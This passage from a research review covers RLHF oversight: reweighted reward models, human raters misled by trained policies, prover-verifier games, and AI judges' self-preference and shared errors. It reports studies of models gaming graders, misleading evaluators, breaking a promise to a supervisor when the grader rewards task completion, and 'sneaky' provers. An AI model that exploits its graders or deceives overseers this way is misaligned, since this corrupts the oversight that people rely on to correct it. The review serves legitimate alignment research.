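Ackermann and colleagues propose a method that needs neither new labels nor new outputs. It retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, but gives more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a pair is

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(a_w|s)\,\pi_i(a_l|s)}{\pi_1(a_w|s)\,\pi_1(a_l|s)}$$

where s is the prompt, a_w and a_l are the preferred and rejected answers, π₁ is the starting policy and π_i is the current one. If the preferred answer has become three times as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the pair's weight is 1.5.

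The procedure works in rounds:

1. Train the policy with the current reward model for 100,000 samples.
2. Calculate how likely the updated policy is to write each answer in the original comparisons.
3. Retrain the reward model with the new weights.
4. Make the updated policy the new reference for the KL penalty, reset the optimiser and the network that predicts scores, and continue training.

On the summarisation task, three rounds raised Pythia-1B's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, as judged by a gold reward model. Three larger models gained between 9 and 28 percentage points. On a chatbot task, two models gained only about 3 points each.

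Much of the improvement seems to come from the new reference for the KL penalty. In a separate test with Pythia-1B, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Updating the reference but keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The original reward model apparently remained useful farther from the starting policy than the usual penalty allowed. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO did not match the full method.

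The weights in the language-model experiments also varied much less than the formula suggests. Exact weights vary enormously for long texts, so the team raised them to the power of 0.001 and smoothed them further. A pair that had become 10⁴³ times less likely would still keep about 90% of its weight. The retrained reward models therefore learned from nearly equal weights, and it is unclear how much the reweighting contributed.

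Reweighting also requires developers to know how likely the original policy was to write each answer, which rules out many public datasets. And it can't add the kinds of answers that only a later policy writes, a limit it shares with the weighted accuracy measure that Shang and colleagues tested.

### Training the grader and policy together

*RLAnything* updates the grader at every step of the policy's training. The policy makes several attempts at a task, and a program checks whether each one succeeded. The grader, a language model, then judges every action three times, giving +1 if it was useful and −1 if not. The action's reward is the final outcome (+1 or −1) plus the average of the three judgments.

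The action's reward also trains the grader. Suppose an attempt fails and the grader judges one action in it three times, giving +1, +1 and −1. The action's reward is −1 for the failure plus the average judgment of 0.33, which equals −0.67. Each judgment receives a reward equal to this number multiplied by the judgment's own value, so the −1 receives 0.67 and each +1 receives −0.67. Training then makes the grader more likely to judge similar actions negatively. If all three judgments agree, they receive the same reward and the grader learns nothing from that action.

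The table separates the effect of training the grader from that of adjusting task difficulty to suit the policy. The results columns are, in order, for ALFWorld, the household simulation; OSWorld, a set of computer desktop tasks; and LiveBench coding problems.

| What changes during training | ALFWorld | OSWorld | LiveBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 39.0% | 40.4% | 31.3% |
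| Policy | 51.1% | 48.3% | 38.8% |
| Policy and grader | 55.6% | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| Policy, grader and tasks | 60.2% | 52.1% | 43.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training the policy with a fixed grader. Training the grader too added 4.5 points on ALFWorld and just over one point on each of the others. Large improvements in the grader sometimes led to only small gains in the policy. In the coding experiment, where the grader wrote unit tests, the share of correct tests on LiveBench rose from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy gained only 1.2 points.

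The method takes a lot of compute. A single ALFWorld training step involves 16 tasks with eight attempts each, an attempt can have up to 40 actions, and the grader may make more than 15,000 judgments. A fixed grader would make them too, but joint training also has to update a second model. The method also needs a reliable check of the final outcome. Without one, the grader would learn mainly from its own judgments, and both models could learn the same errors.

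### Policies that respond to what the grader wants

So far, drift has meant that a policy writes a bad output, receives a high score and becomes more likely to write it again. A policy might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy at four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training.

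They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and that users prefer another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. If the two copies then wrote code differently, the direction of the difference showed whose preference had more influence. The team repeated this with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law in place of users.

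On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become better at learning from the documents. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the four main tests.

Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then giving it a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. With the preferences reversed, the rate was 9%. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that believing the grader rewards honesty made the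 model much more honest.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues also did not measure how often any grader made mistakes. But their findings suggest that a policy can drift in ways that a sample of its current outputs might not reveal. Two policies can write equally good answers under one grader and behave very differently once they believe the grader rewards something else. Retraining the grader would correct some of its errors, but a policy that had learned to adapt to its grader could start looking for the new one's weaknesses.

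## Human raters

Asking people to label a policy's latest outputs can correct an outdated reward model, but only if they judge those outputs about as well as they judged the earlier ones. To test this, researchers must keep the raters, questions and time limit the same and change only the model that wrote the answers. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

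### The same raters before and after training

The team used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens and has two possible answers. The model chooses an answer and writes an argument for it. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model writes a Python program for each problem. The program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests, which number 34 on average.

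The policies were two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The team first trained both on example answers and then with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

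Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to 250 reading questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes per problem and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know which version of a model had written an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more money for correct judgments. The team had dropped 10 of 45 candidates for the reading task and 10 of 20 for programming, for reasons such as carelessness or blind agreement with the model.

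| Training reward | Rater error before | Rater error after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Rater error is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false-acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each comparison. This controls for question difficulty, so only the wrong answers differ.

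Training hardly made the policies more correct, but evaluators approved their outputs 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points more often. In programming, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have been for incorrect programs.

The error rates also indicate what a policy would learn from these raters. If half of a model's answers are right, as was roughly true in the reading task, the rate at which raters accept right answers exceeds the rate at which they accept wrong ones by 1 − 2E, where E is their error rate. With the task-specific reward model, this gap fell from about 14 percentage points before training to −17 afterwards. Policy-gradient training on the raters' verdicts would therefore have pushed the starting model towards right answers and the trained model away from them.

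Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones can't explain the change. In the reading task, error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. In the programming task, they rose for nine of the ten evaluators. Evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

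People's usual checks missed the trained models' mistakes. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, arguments were more consistent, and raters found their invented evidence more convincing. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

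The team also trained models on true correctness and asked people to judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, this was partly because unconvincing arguments led evaluators to choose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

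### Errors in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task had been nearly impossible to learn. The training software cut each story to a few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories and found that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

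In most cases, then, the policy couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. The reward model could still score arguments highly for sounding good, so the policy learned to write arguments like that. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then corrected the setup for the general reward model. Both models received the full story, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the policy had to reason before it answered. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it stayed at about 50%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again left out part of the story, accuracy remained close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, at least with Llama 3.1.

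Chandna and colleagues corrected only this version of the experiment, partly because each run took eight powerful graphics processors about three days. They found that the software for the programming task had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the training without them.

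They also did not repeat the human study. The corrected policy still got 28% of the questions wrong, and it is unknown how often raters would accept those answers.

The original team replied that they withheld the story from the reward model deliberately, to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text. The team also argued that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, especially among developers with limited computing power. The evaluators did have only three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. But they could look for a quotation in the passage, and the reward model could not. The paper also presented its training as standard practice and did not mention the missing text.

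### What the critique weakens

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The training in the reading task wasn't ordinary, and once the errors were fixed, the policy learned to answer correctly instead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence for the claim. It found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. But more misleading language doesn't necessarily mean raters make more mistakes about which answers are right.

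The claim that rater error depends on which model's outputs people rate doesn't require realistic training. It only requires evidence that the same group of raters errs at different rates on two models. Evaluators accepted 65% of the trained reading model's wrong answers, compared with 41% of the starting model's wrong answers to the same questions. A developer who measured false acceptance on the starting model and assumed the same rate for the trained one would have underestimated it by 24 points.

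The flaws make the size of the difference a poor guide to other models. Training rewarded these reading policies for little besides sounding right, so they may have been unusually misleading. The programming result is probably more representative, since most problem descriptions were complete and the reward depended on running the code. However, it comes from only ten evaluators.

### Changing the policy to suit its raters

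Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* that raters can also do worse when training rewards only correct answers. The OpenAI team trained a policy on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only when its final answer matched the answer key. They recruited 75 people and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution. In the main study, they collected 15,983 judgments and balanced right and wrong solutions from each version of the policy, so a change in the share of right answers can't explain the results.

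The policy became much better at solving the problems, but its solutions became harder to check. According to OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), raters worked more slowly and made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the policy could not solve reliably, where a human check would be most useful.

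This seems to conflict with the finding by Wen, Zhong and colleagues that models trained on true correctness misled people less, possibly because the studies emphasise different measures. Raters who reject everything they can't follow will have a low false-acceptance rate but also reject many right answers. The mathematics policy's solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and late in training became largely unintelligible. An answer key gives full reward to a right answer even if nobody can follow the reasoning.

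Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to train the policy to write solutions that a weak grader could check. Their method has two models: a large *prover*, which writes solutions, and a small verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. Each round has two steps:

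1. Train the verifier on right and wrong solutions from the starting model and from earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a high reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a high reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The next verifier is then trained on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again. The sneaky prover keeps producing convincing wrong solutions, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that even a weak verifier can tell apart from them.

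This training used no human judgments, but over successive rounds human raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, even though the prover solved many more problems. The raters and their time limit had not changed, so the improvement came from the prover's solutions.

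The helpful prover gained only about half as much problem-solving accuracy as the policy trained purely on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, while one as large as the prover led to strong performance but solutions that were hard to follow. The method also needs an answer key for the training problems, and the team tested it only on grade-school mathematics.

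In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's solution in a form a small verifier can check, without changing the final answer. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
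|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so it lost almost no accuracy. The gap between the last two rows may overstate the benefit of splitting the work, because the prover in the ordinary game could not reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee mention this as another possible cause of the prover's low accuracy.

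They also did no human study, so it is unknown whether people find the translated solutions easier to judge. This matters because the solver got 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator rewrites those solutions too. The translator's reward discourages it from making wrong answers highly convincing to the verifier, but people might still accept them.

### Practice, expertise and assistance

A measurement of rater accuracy can go out of date even if the policy stays the same, because the raters can change. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% of the time in a later round, after the same pool of workers had gained practice.

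Accuracy also depended on the sentences being rated. The team built an AI fact-checker that could search the web, and picked out the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. A majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6% of all the sentences but only 71.3% of these. The fact-checker's accuracy fell much further, from 87.7% to 60.5%. If training made a policy write more sentences of this kind, the same raters would probably make more mistakes.

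Jain and colleagues then tested whether the fact-checker could help raters with the difficult sentences. Showing raters its search results and selected quotations raised their average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The quotations helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw its reasoning and verdict, they were even more accurate on the sentences it had judged correctly but less accurate on the others, with no clear overall gain. Once raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help.

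An assistant is therefore less useful to raters the more its errors overlap with the policy's. If both were trained from the same model, they may share blind spots, and raters who trust the assistant would then accept the errors they most need to catch. Jain and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

Early work on AI assistance for raters was encouraging. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found many more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better on QuALITY questions than either the assistant alone or people without it.

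More recent results are less favourable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that two simple forms of support gave no overall advantage. In their main experiment, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. An earlier version of the paper (2025) reported that seeing arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the system was wrong, but not overall.

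Recchia and colleagues recommend checking whether any such method does better than deferring to the model. Deference can make raters look more accurate than they are. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts whatever the model says on the rest. If the model is right on 60% of each kind of question, the rater's verdicts are right 76% of the time. With a stronger model that is right on 90% of each kind, they are right 94% of the time. In both cases, the rater accepts 60% of the model's wrong answers. Raters can appear to do better with stronger models without catching a larger share of the models' errors, so comparisons between models should include the false-acceptance rate.

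Expertise helps raters in some tasks. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and online workers rated replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one online worker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. However, judging empathy is quite different from checking whether an answer is correct.

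Even experts often miss errors, especially subtle ones. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts detected 55% of the errors that shifted a rating by four points, but only 29% of those that shifted it by two. They would therefore miss a larger share of errors from a model whose mistakes were smaller.

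### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares raters' accuracy on weaker and stronger models while keeping the questions and conditions the same, and research from 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no such comparison. Experiments with automatic verifiers suggest that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch, but people check answers differently, so the result may not apply to them. The studies by Wen, Zhong and colleagues and by Kirchner and colleagues compare versions of the same starting model, and training can make a model more misleading without making it more capable.

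The effect of time is just as uncertain. Time limits ranged from 45 seconds to ten minutes, but neither team gave comparable raters different amounts of time for the same outputs. With an hour per program, evaluators might have caught most of the errors they missed in ten minutes, and the gap between the two versions might have shrunk. But both error rates might also have fallen equally. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also note that they did not compare raters with different levels of skill, so their results don't show whether the gap would have been smaller with experts.

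## AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough that researchers can test the same judge on several policies of different strength, a comparison that is missing for human raters. Developers must also decide whether the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and whether it comes from the same model family as the policy, choices that don't arise with human raters.

### Reasoning first or answering directly

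In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared reasoning judges with direct judges on short stories, using only models from the Qwen3 family. The gold grader was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. On other pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The team used its verdicts to train ten smaller judges, one of each kind at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold grader on held-out stories more often than the direct judge did.

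The team then used the judges to train policies with *online DPO*. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and DPO made the preferred story more likely. If the two verdicts canceled out, the software dropped the pair. The gold grader compared stories from different training stages and runs, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

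The table shows the highest rating a policy reached with the direct judge minus the highest it reached with the reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the direct judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
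| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero, but the intervals don't account for variation between training runs, and the team ran each setting only once.

Four rows use the same two 4B judges with policies of different sizes. The direct judge goes from trailing the reasoning judge by 35 with the smallest policy to leading it by 302 with the largest. A fixed test set would have favoured the reasoning judge for all four policies, which would have been the right choice for the smallest policy but a much worse one for the largest.

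Policy size also affected how long the 4B reasoning judge remained useful. The two smallest policies were still near their best gold ratings when the record ended at about step 460, but the 4B policy peaked near step 320 and the 8B policy near step 130. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the team did not identify the cause. Gao and colleagues' policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence regardless of size, which is compatible with this result if KL divergence grows faster per step in larger policies.

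More training on fixed pairs could also make a judge less useful. The team saved the 4B reasoning judge at seven stages of its own training and used these versions to train policies. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3% accuracy.

### Limits of the comparison

The gold grader belongs to the same family as the judges and policies, and it answers directly. Raychev and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of their original models when they grade unfamiliar outputs. If the gold grader and the direct judges share such preferences, the direct judges' lead could partly reflect agreement with the gold grader rather than better stories.

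The direct judges learned by supervised fine-tuning on the gold grader's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict. Because the training methods differed, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It also covers only creative writing.

A small check with a different judge, also from the Qwen3 family, was inconclusive. Qwen3-235B compared the best outputs of 4B policies trained with each kind of judge and chose the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases. It did so in 17 of 40 cases when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

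Stories could also get high gold ratings despite obvious faults. With a 4B policy and a 4B direct judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak had the same opening line.

### An experiment with the opposite result

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained with reasoning judges scored higher than those trained with direct judges. The training judges were Qwen3 models, and the gold judge that scored the policies was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one Llama and two Qwen policies with GRPO on general requests for up to 1,200 steps. Every policy trained with a direct judge eventually over-optimised, and using a larger judge only delayed this. The gold judge's scores kept rising for policies trained with reasoning judges.

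Agreement on a fixed test set was also a misleading guide to which judge would train the better policy. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the gold judge, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9. Yet the Llama policy trained with the reasoning judge ended with much higher scores from the gold judge than the one trained with the direct judge.

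The team read more than 100 of the Llama policy's outputs and found that it had earned those scores by learning to mislead AI judges instead of doing what users asked. GPT-4.1 also gave the same outputs high scores on a public benchmark. A gold judge from another model family can therefore share a weakness with the judge used in training.

The two experiments may disagree because their reasoning judges were trained differently. Those in the second experiment first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO, while those in the story experiment trained with GRPO alone. When Liu and colleagues left out the imitation stage in the second experiment, the judges' agreement scores fell by 0.8 and 3.4 points, and the policies over-optimised as they had with direct judges. Imitation may have improved the judges, but it may also have given them the gold judge's weaknesses.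 In that case, the gold judge would probably also overrate any output that the training judge overrated.

### Preference for familiar answers

A judge from the policy's own family might favour the policy's outputs. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. All three favoured their own summaries over those by people and other models. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing or to do unrelated tasks. The better a fine-tuned model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

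A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated justified preference from bias by using tasks with checkable answers. Much of the preference in capable models was justified. Stronger models gave wrong answers less often, but when they did, they favoured those answers more strongly than weaker models favoured theirs. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias.

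Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, removed the effect of answer quality in another way. They used 9,312 judgments by Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, none of which judged its own answers. For each family's answers, they compared the support from that family's judge with the support from the other three judges. Every judge supported its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. The effect remained after they accounted for human verdicts on the same answers.

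Familiarity may explain much of this preference. On average, the judges gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other answers. Accounting for this predictability shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. Hiding the author's name seems to do little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%.

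For training, the size of the preference matters less than how evenly it applies. An equal bonus for all of a policy's outputs would cancel out, as it would with a reward model. If the judge gives a larger bonus to the outputs that are most predictable to it, the policy learns to write predictable text, whether or not that text is better. Both 2026 studies compared answers from different models, so they don't show how much the bonus varies among one policy's outputs.

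### Shared errors

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy is a more serious problem, because its leniency applies to the wrong answers in particular. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap between models with

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

where c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer and c_exp is the probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement.

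Suppose a policy and a judge each answer 70% of a set of two-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58% of the questions (0.7² + 0.3²). If they actually agree on 79%, κ_p is 0.21/0.42, or 0.5. The table shows what happens if the judge accepts only answers that match its own.

| | Independent judge | Judge with κ_p of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
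| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 65% |
| Difference | 40 points | 20 points |
| Verdicts that are right | 70% | 70% |

The two judges have the same accuracy, but the one similar to the policy gives a training signal half as strong. It misses most of the policy's errors because it makes them too.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the team accounted for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model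 51%.

Choosing a judge from another developer may not avoid the problem. Among 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

### Checking a relative's answers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how useful such judgments are for selecting answers. They used 37 models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Models checked their own answers and those of related and unrelated models. The main measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct.

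On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking relatives' answers, and most from checking unrelated models' answers. Among unrelated models, judges accepted more wrong answers and gained less when the other model's solutions resembled their own. After reasoning training, Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers but became better at checking other families' work.

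Leniency is probably only one reason for the small gains from self-checking. In 96% of their outputs, Qwen3 models checked their work while solving the problem. DeepSeek models did so in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks its work this way may already have corrected the errors it can notice by the time it judges its finished answer.

### Training against the model's own verdicts

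In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B policy on its own judgments of its answers to grade-school math problems. An answer format that discouraged reasoning kept the policy's accuracy at about 20%. Training raised the share of its own answers that the policy accepted from 72% to 94%, but did not improve accuracy. Zhou then gave the answers to other judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Acceptance gap, before | After |
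|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model) | 65% | 91% | 31 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 36 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 27 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 21 | 5 |

The acceptance gap is the share of correct answers that a judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones, in percentage points. False acceptance rose by 20 to 26 points for the Qwen judges and by 9 to 15 for the two unrelated judges, so some of the policy's new errors seem to have been tailored to judges from its own model family. But the largest Qwen judge still separated right from wrong answers better than either unrelated judge, so for this policy a strong judge from the same family was more useful than a weaker one from another family.

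Combining judges did not solve the problem either. A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and training directly on the panel's verdicts did not help. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a similar failure in which a doubt shared by several judges led the trained policy to refuse, even with a panel.

Zhou's setting is extreme because the policy is wrong 80% of the time, so the judge has many wrong answers it could accept. When the policy could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap between its judged and true accuracy was only 9 points. The judge's strictness also mattered. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 13% of its own wrong answers, a far smaller share than Qwen3-4B did, and the same training inflated its verdicts less.

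Changing the judge's procedure worked better than changing the judge. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. Just telling it to recompute the solution left the rate at 72%. Committing first works when the judge can solve the problems itself, as this one mostly could. It would help much less if the judge made the same mistakes as the policy.

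Self-judgment carries a further risk if training updates the judge along with the policy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) compared a judge that changed with the policy to a frozen copy. Both runs started with the same update on partly corrupted labels, and performance collapsed much more when the judge changed. In similar experiments, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that rewarding answers too generously did more damage than rewarding them too harshly, and that self-generated rewards drifted towards generosity.

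### Does kinship help or harm?

These findings seem to conflict with those of Malik and colleagues, whose policy learned much less from reward models that had a different starting model from its own. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) give direct evidence that a judge's scores influence a policy more when the two share a base model. Their policies wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge came from the same base model as the policy, but with an added preference for one animal. Each list's score was the probability the judge gave it.

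Training on these scores moved the policy's own preference towards the judge's favourite animal, although the lists never mentioned it. The team detected this effect in 17 of 46 usable combinations of policy, judge and task, but in none with judges from another family. Those judges' scores also depended on their favourite animal, but the lists they favoured were not the ones that moved the policy's preference. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7% and often leaving the policy's sampled answers unchanged. Still, the mechanism suggests that a related judge's scores can be unusually effective at passing on whatever they contain, including the judge's faults.

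The results appear to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Malik and colleagues measured how much a policy improved in training, while most studies of leniency measured verdicts on finished answers, often compared with answers by other models. A related judge can score the policy's outputs too high overall and still rank them against each other well enough to train the policy.

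Reward models and AI judges also differ in what they base their scores on. A reward model learns its scores from labelled comparisons, so it can share the policy's way of representing text without accepting the policy's wrong answers. An AI judge without such training relies on what it already knows, so a judge related to the policy is more likely to be wrong about the same things. The tasks studied also fit this explanation, since most of the evidence on leniency towards errors comes from questions with a definite answer.

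Some training evidence favours dissimilar models. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones in 180 runs. The larger model improved more when its errors differed from the smaller one's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement). After they accounted for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35. The larger model trained directly on the labels, so it could pick up knowledge it lacked. A judge that only scores the policy's own outputs has less opportunity to pass on such knowledge.

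### An experiment that could decide

To isolate the effect of kinship, researchers would have to train at least two policies from different families, each with a judge from either family. If G(p, j) is the improvement of policy p under judge j, and L and Q stand for Llama and Qwen, the effect of kinship is

$$K=\tfrac12\big[G(L,L)+G(Q,Q)-G(L,Q)-G(Q,L)\big]$$

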